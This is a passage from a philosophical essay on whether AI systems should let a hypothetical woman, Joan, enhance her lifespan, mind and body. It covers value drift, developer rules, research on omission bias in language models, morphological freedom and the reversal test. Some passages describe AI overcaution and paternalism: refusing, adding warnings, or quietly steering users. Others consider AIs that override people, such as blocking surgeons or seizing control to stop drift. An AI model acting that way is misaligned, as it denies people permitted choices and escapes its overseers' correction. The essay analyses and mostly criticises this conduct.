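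The implant would give Joan both a talent for mathematics and a love of it. Dearnaley allows implants that leave values alone, so the talent is acceptable. Her present wish to love mathematics also counts, because she formed it with an ordinary brain. After the operation, however, the AI would go by what she would have wanted without the implant. If it considered only her old tastes, it would keep offering her concerts she now found dull. If it also considered her old ambition, it would help her with mathematics, but only because she had wanted this before the operation. In either case, it would disregard any new ambition that grew out of the implanted taste.

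Because Dearnaley's rule is so strict, the AI would gain nothing from a taste it had installed, and would therefore have no reason to operate on Joan's unwilling neighbour. But the rule protects the neighbour by treating the taste Joan chose exactly like one that somebody forced on her.

### Why should fitness decide which values count?

Dearnaley's main reason is that evolved values roughly track what a species needs to survive, while the values in an implant are whatever its designer chose. His other reason is safety, since people who could still live by hunting and gathering would eventually rebuild if a war destroyed modern technology.

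The evolutionary origin of values can equally be a reason to doubt them. *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) examines what arguments for such doubt imply for AI. These arguments start from the idea that natural selection favours attitudes that help creatures leave descendants, whether or not those attitudes are correct. If this is a reason to doubt the values people already have, the fact that new values would help people thrive with stone tools can hardly be a reason to trust them.

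Terrible values could also pass the test. Suppose engineers made a group fiercely loyal to its own members and merciless to everyone else. If the group defeated its neighbours, its new values would pass for the same reason as Dearnaley's more peaceful change. Joan's love of mathematics harms nobody, but it would fail because it came from a device.

The safety argument is better, but it supports a different rule. It is a reason to ensure that enough people could survive a catastrophe, and has little bearing on how an AI should treat someone whose values have changed. Dearnaley himself suggests that altered people might pose no problem if their changes depended on a monthly pill and wore off when supplies ran out. An implant that stopped working without maintenance would meet the same need. If Joan's old tastes returned when it failed, her love of mathematics would not make humanity less prepared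 for disaster.

People don't usually treat their evolved drives as having special authority either. In reply to a critic, Dearnaley points out that many people pay for the drug Ozempic to weaken their hunger, and says he would give up thirst too if he safely could. If people can reasonably reject an evolved appetite because they don't value it, they can also value a taste that evolution did not give them. Whether Joan chose her new taste freely and knew what it involved seems more relevant than whether her descendants could live by hunting.

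### Does drift have to mean loss?

Even if Dearnaley's remedy is wrong, the drift he fears could still happen. He estimates a roughly 50% chance that human values will eventually change beyond recognition.

One reader replied that a well-designed AI would foresee this drift. It would know that people are often unsure what they want, especially in strange circumstances, and would not simply accept their latest opinions. Another argued that an AI clever enough to foresee the loss of everything people value would act to prevent it. At the very least, it could cure some diseases, stop anyone from building another superhuman AI and switch itself off. Dearnaley answered that an AI that served the people of each period would have no reason to prefer the views of the people who first built it. He seems right, because an AI that predicted the drift would try to prevent it only if its goal gave weight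 to what earlier people wanted.

The second reader also distinguished terminal values, which people hold for their own sake, from instrumental values, which they hold as means to something else. Learning new facts should change only the instrumental values, so the reader proposed fixing people's terminal values as soon as superhuman AI arrived. Dearnaley doubted that anyone could separate the two cleanly, and pointed out that many Christians want, for its own sake, to become better Christians, which includes changing their own terminal values. Joan's wish to love mathematics may be similar. The reader allowed an exception for people who value the process of changing their terminal values, though he suspected that most who claim to are confused. Fixing Joan's terminal values would therefore protect either her love of music or her wish to move on from it, depending on how the AI classified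 them.

A third reader asked what would make values keep changing, since people who revise their values to remove contradictions or respond to practical pressures should stop once they have dealt with those. Dearnaley replied that values also follow fashion, as skirt lengths do, and that genetic engineering could make a fashion permanent. He imagined a society that had a craze for blue cheese and engineered its children to love it.

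His example shows how drift could continue, but not that it would be random or ruinous. In the simple model, nothing influences the direction of the next step. Real people would choose their changes, and many would refuse to give up their affection for their children or their dislike of cruelty. These refusals would pull people towards their existing values even without a regulariser, which makes the random walk a poor forecast. They would not be reliable, though, because an AI could gradually persuade people to stop refusing.

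The distance values move is also a bad measure of loss. Values in the United States changed a great deal between 1800 and 2000, and few people now would want to reverse the abolition of slavery. A shift in taste from music to mathematics might be as large by some measure as the disappearance of compassion, but far less serious. Judging whether drift has destroyed something important requires a view about which values are important, and neither distance nor a survival test provides one.

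Dearnaley says he would worry less if people were settling other stars and changing in different directions, because each thing he valued would probably survive among some of them. The same reasoning applies on a smaller scale to Joan. Her love of mathematics would not pass to any children she had, and millions of other people would still spend their evenings on music. Dearnaley fears changes that spread through the whole population and are hard to undo, which gives an AI little reason to stop one woman from having an implant.

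## Do today's AI systems lean towards keeping people as they are?

The AIs that Yudkowsky and Dearnaley describe don't exist, but Joan could put her three requests to a chatbot today. It couldn't build her a lunar body, but it could explain the research, help her look for a surgeon or try to talk her out of the idea. Its response would depend partly on its developer's written rules and partly on tendencies it learned in training, which may not match those rules.

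### What the developers' rules say

One set of rules is *Claude's Constitution*, which the AI company Anthropic published in January 2026 and uses to train its Claude models. It says the models should respect a user's right to make decisions "within their own life and purview". If a user plans to do something legal but very dangerous, a model can express concern and should accept that the decision is theirs. It should care about the user's long-term wellbeing without being paternalistic. The document also lists ways of being too cautious, such as moralising to people who haven't asked for ethical guidance, doubting users' ability to make informed decisions and giving poor medical answers out of caution.

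The passage on personal autonomy gives a dangerous activity and a risky personal venture as examples, so applying it to an altered body takes some interpretation. Read that way, it implies that a model should tell Joan about the dangers of the lifespan treatment and then help her investigate it. But the passage covers legal activities, and an experimental brain implant might not be legal. For minor crimes that harm only the person committing them, such as mild drug use, Anthropic asks its models to take care and weigh the harms against the benefits. Joan's consent would be one reason to help her.

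A conservative about human nature could accept all this and still say the lunar body isn't within Joan's own purview, because it affects the people she leaves behind. Under the constitution, models should consider harm to other people and to society, and give more weight to harms that are widespread or hard to reverse. Joan's implant would affect few people besides her. A programme to edit the genes of every child in a country would affect millions, including descendants who had no say. So a model could consistently help Joan and hesitate over the programme.

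Anthropic also doesn't want its models to take actions that could cause severe or irreversible harm, even when a user asks for them. Joan's conversion to a lunar body might well be irreversible, but the two sides disagree about whether it would be a harm. An AI that counted any unusual body as damage would see this instruction as a reason to refuse, while one that accepted Joan's view of her own good would see no harm to avoid. Anthropic relies on the model's judgement in such cases because fixed rules often fail in unforeseen situations, though it acknowledges that this makes the model's behaviour harder to predict.

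Narrow training could also have broad, harmful effects. Anthropic gives the example of a model that learns to always recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when this doesn't serve the person. The model might conclude that it is the kind of entity that puts protecting itself ahead of helping people. Similarly, a model that learned to add a warning whenever someone asked about altering a healthy body might come to treat healthy bodies as things to preserve, though its trainers never intended this.

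Anthropic's constitution gives the highest priority to models not undermining the people who oversee and correct them, whereas Everitt and colleagues expected an ideal agent to resist anyone who tried to change its goal. Anthropic also expects to revise the constitution, and concedes that parts of it may come to look "deeply wrong in retrospect". So if a model had too narrow an idea of a human being, its makers should be able to retrain it. This depends on the model behaving as intended, which Anthropic warns may not always happen. The constitution also covers only Anthropic's general-access models, and some specialised models, perhaps including a surgical AI, don't fully fit it.

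Businesses that build products on Claude can restrict what it discusses. A clinic might tell it not to talk about enhancement at all. Claude should still tell Joan that it can't help with her question, even if it can't say why, so that she can look for help elsewhere. The refusal then doesn't stop her, as long as she has somewhere else to go.

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has a comparable document called the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) promises users intellectual freedom to explore and debate "without arbitrary restrictions", along with guardrails against real harm. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) adds that the company wants more people to be able to understand and help shape AI. These commitments are general, so people who disagree about enhancement would apply them differently. A ban on advice about implants, for example, would be an arbitrary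 restriction to a transhumanist but might be a guardrail to a conservative.

### A preference for doing nothing

A model may have a bias that nobody wrote into its rules. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, asked a range of language models to advise on people's decisions in realistic dilemmas, or to answer as a person would. They compared the answers with those of a representative US sample of 285 people. Some of the 22 dilemmas set self-interest against the common good, and the models were more altruistic than the people in these. In others, which set a moral rule against a better overall result, the models usually favoured inaction over action, and did so more strongly than the people. Psychologists call this preference for inaction omission bias.

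The paper's preprint, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, describes a second experiment with 490 people. The models again preferred inaction, and all except GPT-4o also tended to answer "no", which the people did not. Rewording a question could therefore change a model's decision even when the physical action stayed the same. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* reports that the models also had both biases in more naturalistic dilemmas, where the human participants had neither.

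A tendency to say "no" could easily look like opposition to enhancement. Suppose a model is neutral about Joan's lifespan treatment but says "no" 70% of the time to any question about it. The model will seem to oppose the treatment if a researcher asks, "Should Joan have the treatment?", and to support it if the researcher asks, "Should Joan turn the treatment down?" The researcher would have to ask both questions to discover that the model has no view.

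Omission bias is also different from status quo bias, a preference for the present state of affairs. Some philosophers blame status quo bias for opposition to enhancement. The two biases usually favour the same choice for Joan, because she stays as she is if nobody does anything. But suppose she already has the implant and its battery will run out tomorrow. A model with omission bias would lean towards letting it run out, while a model with status quo bias would lean towards replacing it. The finding that models favour inaction doesn't show which they would choose.

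An AI with a strong omission bias would also be poorly suited to preventing enhancement. It might advise Joan against the operation or decline to perform it, but it would have to act to stop her surgeons. The bias is therefore some evidence that models would be reluctant to help with enhancement, and slight evidence that they would not prevent it.

Even this evidence depends on how researchers ask the questions. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' answers to moral questions could shift when the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" became "(A)" and "(B)". They concluded that earlier claims about models' moral judgements did not hold up, because the way researchers had presented the options had distorted the results. Cheung and colleagues found models' preference for inaction in two experiments, so it is less likely to be an accident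 of wording. But the models they tested date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

### How to test a model on Joan's requests

A better test would separate the effects of the features of a case that might lead a model to answer unfavourably. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* uses a method of this kind on dilemmas about self-driving cars. It covers several generations of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama models and measures nine preferences separately, including those for inaction over action, young people over old and fit people over unfit. It measures each preference by the average marginal component effect, which is the average change in the probability of a choice when one feature changes and the others vary.

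To apply this to enhancement, researchers could describe several hundred patients who differed at random in their age, the change they wanted, whether it treated a disease, whether it came from study or a device, and whether a doctor had to act to bring it about. They would then ask the model whether each patient should go ahead. The effect of using a device would be

$$\text{Effect} = P(\text{approve} \mid \text{device}) - P(\text{approve} \mid \text{study})$$

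with each probability averaged over the other features. Suppose the model approved of 80% of the patients who learned mathematics by study and 50% of those who used an implant. The effect would be −30 percentage points. If the model was only reluctant to recommend action, changing the doctor's role would have a large effect, but changing from study to an implant would have little. The researchers would also need to vary the wording and the labels, for the reasons Oh and Demberg give.

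A good result on this test would still be weak evidence about a system that could enforce its views. A chatbot gives advice about a person described in a few sentences, and Joan can ignore it. An AI that ran a hospital might have been trained with rewards for patients' results. Those rewards could favour typical patients, even if the AI supported morphological freedom when asked. A chatbot's disapproval is also weak evidence that an AI would block a change, because models advise against many things they would never try to prevent.

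### Inheriting people's opinions

Language models learn from what people write, and most then learn from people's ratings of their answers. If many of those people dislike enhancement, a model could learn the same view. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that models' default answers give too much weight to the views of Western, liberal and educated people. It also cites Sorensen and colleagues, who found that standard alignment training made models' answers less varied and less like the range of human opinion.

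A loss of variety could turn a small majority into near unanimity. Suppose 60% of raters disapprove of Joan's implant and 40% approve. A model that reflected the range of opinion would give each view about as often as people do, or explain both, while one that always gave the most likely answer would disapprove every time. If the percentages were reversed, it would always approve, and the conservative view would disappear.

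Raters' personal tastes may matter less than this suggests. Laukkonen and colleagues discuss an argument by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues that raters judge whether an answer meets standards for an assistant, such as being helpful and harmless, rather than reporting what they want for themselves. Someone who would never have a brain implant could therefore give top marks to a clear explanation of how to get one. But raters can still disagree about what is harmless, and one who thinks an implant damages a person may mark down the same explanation for helping someone get one.

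Some developers have asked the public what principles their models should follow. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project recruited a representative group of about a thousand people to draft principles for a model. According to Laukkonen and colleagues, the resulting model showed less social bias and did equally well on benchmarks. OpenAI surveyed more than a thousand people worldwide and changed parts of its Model Spec where they disagreed with it, though it rejected some proposals as too risky. A rule about enhancement has more legitimacy if the public helps write it than if a few engineers decide it alone, but public involvement doesn't protect Joan if most participants find lunar bodies repellent. Governments can also settle such questions themselves, as China does by requiring generative AI to conform to core socialist values.

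### Training AI to help people flourish

*Positive Alignment* mainly proposes a different kind of training. Its authors come from universities and from companies including Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, but write in their own names. The paper argues that most alignment research only tries to stop AI from doing harm. A model could obey every safety rule and still flatter its users or make them dependent on it. The paper calls for AI that remains safe and also actively supports human and ecological flourishing. Its precedent is positive psychology, which went beyond treating mental illness to study how people could raise their wellbeing above normal levels. This resembles the distinction between treatment and enhancement, although the methods are very different from surgery.

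The proposal doesn't choose a single theory of the good life. It describes four families of theory, and they could give different verdicts on Joan's implant:

| What makes a life go well | What an AI would ask about the implant |
|---|---|
| Happiness | Would Joan enjoy her life more? |
| Getting what one wants, on an informed view | Does she want to love mathematics, and would she get what she wants? |
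| Certain goods, whether or not anyone wants them | Would she achieve and understand more? |
| Excellent use of characteristic human capacities | Is an implanted talent a human capacity at all? |

An AI that relied only on the last theory might have a reason to keep Joan as she is, but Laukkonen and colleagues want an AI to recognise all four theories and reason about the conflicts between them. They also say that needs and values change over a lifetime and that an AI should treat its users as people who develop, which rules out reward lock-in, at least as an aim.

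The paper argues that individuals and communities must keep the ability to decide for themselves what counts as flourishing. It distinguishes consented guidance, in which a user authorises an AI to help her live up to her own higher-order goals, from technocratic imposition, in which someone else sets or enforces those goals. If Joan asked her assistant to make her study every evening because she wants to become a mathematician, that would be consented guidance. If the assistant decided that she was happier as a music lover and quietly steered her away from the implant, it would be imposing a goal on her, even if it was right about her happiness.

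The training could work against this aim. Laukkonen and colleagues recommend adding more material that exemplifies human flourishing, which will mostly describe people with unaided brains and ordinary lifespans. An AI might learn that such brains and lifespans are part of flourishing, just as a medical AI might learn that they are part of being human. It would then have a reason to discourage Joan that an AI trained only to avoid harm would not have. They also suggest generating artificial examples where natural ones are scarce, and trainers could use these to show people living happily at 150.

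Individuals and communities may also disagree. Suppose Joan belongs to a religious community that regards the implant as a rejection of God's gifts. The paper gives weight to both the individual and the community, and observes that a person's flourishing is hard to separate from that of her family and society. It proposes handling such disagreements through many centres of authority. Communities could set the norms for AI on their own platforms, and members could leave and start others. Users could also add sets of values to a general model, such as a homeschooling package from an educational charity. Joan could then use an assistant with transhumanist values while her neighbour used a cautious one.

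This would work well for advice, since one person's assistant needn't change what another person hears. But if a single AI controlled the supply of implants, being able to choose her assistant wouldn't let Joan choose among surgeons. Laukkonen and colleagues leave open when an AI may resist a user's stated wishes for the sake of her longer-term flourishing, and who has the standing to define that flourishing if the two conflict.

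## Why hold that people may change their own bodies and minds?

Transhumanists would let each person decide what counts as their own flourishing. Some argue that people have a right to change themselves even if the change turns out badly. Others argue that longer lives and greater abilities could be very good for people, so an AI that withheld them would do harm even if it violated nobody's rights.

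### From self-ownership to a right

The philosopher Max More led a transhumanist group called the Extropians in the 1990s. According to Sandberg's *Morphological freedom and the limits to transforming the body*, More originally defined morphological freedom as the ability to alter one's bodily form through technology. Having this ability does not by itself establish a right to use it, since people can do many things that others may justly forbid.

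More's idea of self-ownership came closer. In a mailing-list message about the Extropian principles, More (1996) listed its components, including self-direction, personal responsibility, respect for others and voluntary relationships. But the list is more about how a person who owns herself should live than about what other people owe her.

*The Transhumanist Declaration* (Baily, Sandberg and colleagues, 1998) is a joint statement whose co-authors include More and Bostrom. The current version, which the board of Humanity+ adopted in 2009, describes a future in which people overcome ageing, cognitive shortcomings and confinement to Earth. These goals cover all three of Joan's requests. The declaration favours "wide personal choice" about enhancement technologies, but doesn't explain why blocking Joan would wrong her.

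Anders Sandberg, a neuroscientist by training, had offered an explanation in a talk in Berlin in 2001, which became the essay *Morphological Freedom*. He turned More's ability into a moral right and derived it from rights that most people already accept:

- People have a right to life, meaning that nobody may prevent them from surviving, and a right to seek happiness.
- People have different ideas of happiness and disagree about how to reach it. To survive and seek happiness, they therefore need a right to act freely.
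- Anyone who can threaten or control a person's body can control what that person does. The right to freedom therefore requires a right to one's own body.
- Some people need to change their bodies to pursue happiness as they see it. The right to freedom and the right to one's body therefore give them a right to modify it.

Sandberg extends this to the mind. He argues that because people think with their brains, freedom of thought implies freedom of brain activity, and that forbidding a change to the brain also forbids the thoughts it would have made possible.

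The weakest step in the argument is from owning a body to having a right to modify it. Joan's right to her body explains why nobody may operate on her against her will, but a law against buying a lunar body could stop her without anyone touching her. Sandberg relies here on the right to freedom, which is limited because people may not do whatever their happiness requires. The argument therefore creates a strong presumption in Joan's favour, which an opponent could still try to overcome.

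Her lifespan treatment doesn't depend on that step. If nobody may prevent her from surviving, an AI that stopped the treatment would violate the right to life itself. Elizabeth Parrish, head of the company BioViva, said she had tried an experimental gene therapy on herself at a clinic outside the United States. She used similar reasoning, saying that she was suffering from a lethal hereditary disease called ageing.

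Many philosophers doubt that natural rights exist. Sandberg replies that even if people invented rights to protect one another, the rights to life and liberty would be among them, and some degree of morphological freedom would follow. A critic in The New Atlantis described morphological freedom as an attempt to push modern liberalism to its logical extreme. Sandberg could accept this description, since he derives the right from liberal premises. To refute him, the critic would have to show which of those premises fails when applied to the body.

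### Freedom from interference and a claim to help

Sandberg states the right using the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld's terms. A person has a liberty to change her body, which means that she does no wrong by changing it. She also has a claim against other people, who have a duty not to interfere, but she has no claim to their help. If she wanted green skin, others could not rightly stop her but would not have to provide it, although compassion might sometimes give them a separate duty to help.

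By this standard, an AI would violate Joan's right if it locked the operating theatre, cancelled the order for her bones or changed her back afterwards, but not if it only declined to operate. For Sandberg, the difference between prevention and refusal is therefore moral as well as technical.

However, his reason for excusing people who refuse may not excuse a machine. He thinks it would be unreasonable to make people support changes that they consider harmful or unethical. That applies to a surgeon who objects on grounds of conscience, but it doesn't seem to apply to an AI that refuses because its training data contained no examples of long lives, especially if that AI controls every operating theatre.

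Some of Sandberg's critics think that a right to non-interference is too weak even among people. Gregor Wolbring, who writes on disability, argues that it lets the most able members of society set the standard and leave others behind. Dale Carrico argues that real consent needs positive conditions such as trustworthy information, universal healthcare or a guaranteed income. Sandberg sees this mostly as the familiar dispute between liberals and social democrats over how to share resources. That reply is fair when surgeons are scarce, but it doesn't apply if an AI could build Joan's body with few resources and refuses because the result would be unusual.

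### Protection for people who refuse

Morphological freedom also includes the freedom to stay the same. Sandberg imagines a government official who wants to save money by curing disabled people. Many would welcome a cure, but others have made their disability part of who they are and would experience a compulsory cure as an attack on their dignity. In a mailing-list exchange soon after his talk, Sandberg (2001) agreed with a reader that a "right to remain handicapped" was important and noted that some self-described transhumanists had angered disabled people by rejecting it.

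Sandberg thinks a ban on forced treatment would not protect these people enough. The official could still call them irresponsible for wasting public money, so they also need protection from discrimination. He adds that laws based only on fear of new medicine would lose support as the medicine became familiar. A law that also let people obtain the changes they wanted would keep its supporters and give them a reason to defend the freedom of those who refused.

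His case against central control applies especially to a powerful AI. Individuals may make mistakes as often as governments do, but a government's mistake affects everyone under it. Suppose a million people must decide whether to have an implant, and each decision has a one in ten chance of being wrong. If they decide separately, about 100,000 will choose badly. If one AI decides for all of them with the same error rate, the average number of mistakes is still 100,000, but there is a one in ten chance that all million suffer the same mistake. They would also have nobody to learn from, because nobody would have chosen differently.

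People can face pressure to enhance themselves even if no official or AI forces them. Sandberg expects some people to reject popular enhancements to remain distinctive, and he thinks a society that values diversity will value those people too. This is a reason to expect some people to refuse, but they may still be worse off for refusing. The mathematician Paul Erdős took amphetamines while solving problems for the last 25 years of his life, and mathematicians don't care how someone reaches a proof as long as it is correct. If Joan's implant made her much faster, her unenhanced colleagues would have no rules to protect them like the ones athletes have. They would still have the right to refuse an implant, but they might lose their jobs.

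This objection is serious, but it is a better argument for helping people who refuse enhancement than for banning it. Employers already reward education, yet few people think the state should forbid evening classes to protect workers who would rather not take them.

### Changes to the self that holds the right

Joan's implant is a harder case for Sandberg than her other requests. His 2001 argument covers informed, consenting adults, but he sets aside deliberate changes to the brain's motivational systems. The argument therefore covers the talent for mathematics that the implant would give Joan, but the taste for mathematics is one of the cases he calls troublesome. He says that every ethical system has such borderline cases and that they are no reason to give up the general principle.

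In his later chapter, Sandberg follows the philosopher Patrick Hopkins in considering three possible foundations for the right, each with different limits. A right based on autonomy can't cover a change that destroys autonomy, such as an implant that made Joan obey its manufacturer. A right based on people's interests excludes nearly every permanent loss of intelligence, even a voluntary one. A right based on a human nature that includes the drive to change oneself can't cover removing that drive. Sandberg notes the paradox that human openness to change would then be the one thing people could not change.

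A new taste for mathematics stays within these limits as long as Joan can still reflect, change her mind and have the implant removed. So the right can cover some changes to the self that holds it. An AI that respected the right would have to distinguish a change in what Joan enjoys from a change in her ability to decide, because only the second would undermine the reason for leaving the choice to her.

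Many people seem reluctant to enhance the traits they consider central to who they are. Sandberg cites a survey in which 35% to 54% of students were willing to enhance traits such as reflexes, rote memory or mathematical ability. Only 13% were willing to enhance their empathy and 9% their kindness, which they regarded as more central. If most people feel this way, they would leave many of their central traits unchanged even if they had a right to change them and no AI stood in the way. But the students were considering drugs for themselves at the time, and people who had lived among the enhanced for decades might answer differently.

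### Could a posthuman life be better?

Joan might have a right to do something foolish, but Bostrom (2013) goes further in *Why I want to be a posthuman when I grow up*, arguing that becoming posthuman could be good for her. He defines a posthuman as a human being with at least one posthuman capacity, and concentrates on healthy lifespan, cognition and emotion. He argues that some posthuman ways of living would be very good, and that it could be very good for existing people to adopt them. He needs both claims because a wonderful life doesn't benefit Joan if someone else lives it.

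*Transhumanist Values* starts from how little people know about what is possible. Chimpanzees can't understand human philosophy or the complexities of human society, and Bostrom thinks humans may be equally unable to imagine what posthumans would value. Longer lives might also let people mature in ways that nobody has had time for. He wonders what Beethoven and Goethe would be like if they were still alive and healthy. They might have become "rigid old grumps", but they might have reached a maturity that nobody can yet picture, and he considers this possibility a reason to find out.

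The ways of living we don't know about could include terrible ones as well as good ones. Bostrom's argument therefore supports careful exploration, which he recommends, much better than it supports changing everyone at once. It favours letting Joan go first if she wants to, particularly if she can report back.

Bostrom also doesn't ask people to abandon their present values. On Lewis's theory of value, some posthuman ways of living may already fit Joan's ideals, even if her present brain can't appreciate them. If so, an AI that preserved only what people currently recognise as good could fail to serve the values they already have.

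Joan also has to survive the change as the same person. Bostrom thinks additions threaten a person's identity less than losses do, as long as she keeps most of her important memories, activities and feelings. People survive a good education or an unexpected cure, though both can transform a life. The lifespan treatment and the talent for mathematics should pass this test easily. The new taste is a less clear case because it replaces Joan's love of music, but few people would say that someone who lost interest in music had died.

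Bostrom strongly opposes replacing people who already exist, because the benefits are supposed to go to them. He rejects a world in which someone painlessly kills all six billion people and substitutes six billion very similar ones, because human beings are not disposable. He would object even more to the contented robots that Armstrong's typicality reward was meant to prevent.

Bostrom also argues, in his paper on posthuman dignity, that humans and posthumans could both have dignity. The word can mean the moral status that entitles someone to basic respect, or a quality of worthiness that people have in different degrees. Western societies gradually extended full moral status to women, to men without property and to people who were not white, without taking it from those who already had it. Similarly, respecting Joan at 150 wouldn't require respecting her 80-year-old neighbour any less.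 An enhanced person might also have more dignity in the second sense, for instance through greater self-control. This answers the claim that posthuman dignity must reduce human dignity, although it doesn't guarantee that posthumans would treat everyone else well.

### The reversal test

Many people still feel that 150 years would be too long. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, suspect that such judgements often reflect status quo bias, which they treat as an error of reasoning. In one study they cite, two groups of California electricity customers chose among six combinations of price and reliability, and most people in each group preferred what they already had. In the group with reliable service, 60.2% preferred to keep it, and only 5.7% chose the other group's cheaper, less reliable service. In the other group, 58.3% preferred their own service, and only 5.8% chose the more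 reliable one.

To check for this bias, Bostrom and Ord ask anyone who opposes an increase in something to consider a decrease. Write $V(L)$ for how good things would be overall if people typically stayed healthy until age $L$. Someone who thinks that five extra years would be bad, and that five fewer years would be bad too, believes that

$$V(75) < V(80) > V(85)$$

Suppose someone thinks that living to 75 or to 85 would be worse than living as long as people do now. If the value of a lifespan changes smoothly with its length, it must peak somewhere between those ages. Most points on a curve are not peaks, so it would be a remarkable coincidence for the best lifespan to be the one people happen to have. The person may have a good explanation, but unless they give it, there is reason to suspect status quo bias.

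*Beyond Therapy*, a report by the US President's Council on Bioethics, came close to applying this test. The council worried that much longer lives might be worth less, and wondered whether lives had already become too long. It then said it would not want to shorten them, but did not consider the present average ideal. Bostrom and Ord complain that it dropped the subject there. Life expectancy in the United States had risen by thirty years in a century, so anyone who thinks the current average is best must explain why the ideal rose too. The council noted that the maximum lifespan had hardly changed, but anyone who thinks the current maximum is best must also explain why.

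The test is less decisive for Joan, who wants 70 more years. Losing 70 years instead would leave people with only ten, which is obviously worse. Someone who rejects both changes only has to believe that the best lifespan is between 10 and 150 years, and that belief isn't suspicious. Bostrom and Ord acknowledge that their test gives weaker verdicts on very large changes. But an opponent who rejects 150 years still has to say whether 90 would be better than 80, then whether 100 would be better than 90, and why the improvement stops where it does.

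An AI that rewards typical lives would fail the test by design, because it would penalise unusually short and unusually long lives for being rare. It would therefore treat the present range of lifespans as best without any reason.

### In defence of the present lifespan

Bostrom and Ord test their argument mainly on intelligence, and they anticipate several defences of the status quo that also apply to lifespan.

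Evolution may already have set a human trait at its best level. This is plausible for the size of the heart relative to the body, since natural selection would have removed animals with badly proportioned hearts. It is much less plausible for lifespan, because our ancestors lived in dangerous conditions, where a body that could last 150 years would seldom have survived that long. Evolution also favours traits that spread genes, whether or not they make people's lives go well.

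A change can also cause more disruption than it is worth. The United States might reasonably keep its old units of measurement even if the metric system is better. Bostrom and Ord accept a similar argument against making everyone four inches taller, because people would need new clothes, vehicles and buildings for no obvious benefit. Longer lives would disrupt pensions and careers, but they would also bring large benefits, and societies would make most of the adjustments only once. Some problems might last, such as slower turnover among leaders. But someone who objects to slower turnover should say whether shortening lives to speed it up would be an improvement.

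The argument from risk is harder to dismiss. If the possible losses are much larger than the possible gains, people may have reason to stay as they are even if they doubt that this is best. Bostrom and Ord reply that uncertainty includes unexpected benefits. A tribe of early hominids debating whether to become as intelligent as modern humans could not have foreseen poetry or science. They add that greater intelligence would help people deal with other dangers, such as pandemics. This second point supports Joan's implant better than her long life, since living longer doesn't by itself make anyone better at stopping a pandemic.

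Bostrom and Ord add a double reversal test to take these considerations together. Suppose pollution is about to cut healthy life from 80 years to 70, and a permanent treatment can add ten years to offset it. Most people would accept the treatment. Decades later the pollution clears, and healthy life is about to rise to 90. People who would reject taking up heavy smoking to bring it back to 80 seem to think that 90 is better than 80, even after allowing for the costs and risks of the change. They would then have a reason to want the treatment in a world that was never polluted.

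The example separates two meanings of the status quo, which correspond to two of the baselines used in research on side effects. An AI that measured change from the starting state would try to keep lifespans at 80 years and might favor the smoking, whereas one that measured change from inaction would let lifespans rise. A critic can object that people may refuse to smoke because they think it wrong to damage anyone's health, rather than because they prefer longer lives overall. Bostrom and Ord allow for moral constraints of this kind but confine their argument to consequences.

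Clarke (2016) argues that the test needs modification, that its defenders overlook one way to meet its burden of proof, and that it is useful in fewer situations than they claim. The philosopher Jacob Nebel responds more directly, arguing that it can be reasonable to prefer an existing good thing to a better replacement. Even so, the test is a useful challenge to anyone who says 150 years is too long to live but can't explain what is right about 80.

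### Unequal access and choices for children

If only rich people could afford Joan's treatment, it might make society more unequal. Sandberg expects new technology to become cheaper and spread within a generation. Bostrom wants everyone to have the opportunity and sees that as a reason to move faster. Neither can promise that prices will fall. Bostrom and Ord ask whether the world would be better if the rich suffered slight brain damage instead. They also ask whether, when only elites were educated, it would have been better if nobody had learned to read. They concede that asking about the opposite change works poorly for people of average welfare, since making them better or worse off would increase inequality. They would probably prefer to offer a treatment like Joan's through public healthcare at an affordable price.

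Sandberg's right belongs to consenting adults, so Joan can't use it to justify editing her baby's genes. Bostrom and Ord observe that parents already influence what their children will be like, for example by taking folic acid during pregnancy or choosing when to conceive. They ask anyone who opposes more control whether less control would be better. The philosopher Michael Sandel seems to think it would, so his opposition to genetic enhancement may pass their test. Even if longer lives are better for newborns, a baby has made no request for an AI to respect, and someone else would have to take responsibility for the choice.

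## Do dignity, equality and a good life depend on human nature as it is?

The case for letting Joan change herself assumes that her rights, her freedom and the value of her life would survive the change. Several critics of enhancement doubt this, arguing that these goods depend on features everyone now shares, such as genes nobody chose and a limited lifespan. If they are right, an AI that preserved those features would be protecting something important, even if it did so only because it had never encountered anyone without them.

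### Equal rights and a shared essence

The political scientist Francis Fukuyama argues in *Our Posthuman Future* (2002) that enhancement threatens equality:

1. People differ in intelligence, strength and character, so their equal rights must rest on something they all share.
2. What they share is human nature, the behaviour and characteristics typical of the species because of its genes.
3. Radical enhancement would change this nature in some people and leave it as it was in others.
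4. Radical enhancement would therefore remove the basis of equal rights.

Fukuyama calls the shared basis Factor X. He identifies it with the whole that reason, moral choice and emotion form together, not with any one of them. He thinks the parts depend on one another, so people who never felt jealousy might never feel love either. Even Joan's new taste for mathematics might then change parts of her that nobody meant to change.

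Another good reply, besides Bostrom's claim that humans and posthumans could both have dignity, is that people need only meet a minimum standard to have equal rights. Voters aged 20 and 60 have one vote each, although the older one has more experience, because the law sets only a minimum age. The philosopher Allen Buchanan argues similarly that anyone who can understand and act on reasons has the full moral status of a person, and that being better at this doesn't give them a higher status. Joan would be above the minimum before and after her operation, and so would her neighbour. Enhanced people might still treat others badly, but sharing a human nature with the people they enslaved didn't stop slaveholders from doing so.

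Requiring a minimum level of ability may exclude newborn babies and people with severe cognitive disabilities. Fukuyama's account includes them because they are human. *Bioethics and Transhumanism* (Porter 2017) discusses a proposal by Joseph Vukov that would include them without limiting rights to one species. On this view, someone is a person if and only if she belongs to a natural kind whose members normally have some advanced cognitive capacity. A natural kind must have standards of normal functioning, so there can be an impaired dog but not an impaired circle. A cognitively impaired human being is a person because human beings normally have the capacity, and an intelligent alien could be a person too.

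Porter points out that posthumans who were as far ahead of humans as humans are of beetles might still not regard human reasoning as advanced, and so might not regard humans as persons. None of Joan's changes would take her anywhere near that far.

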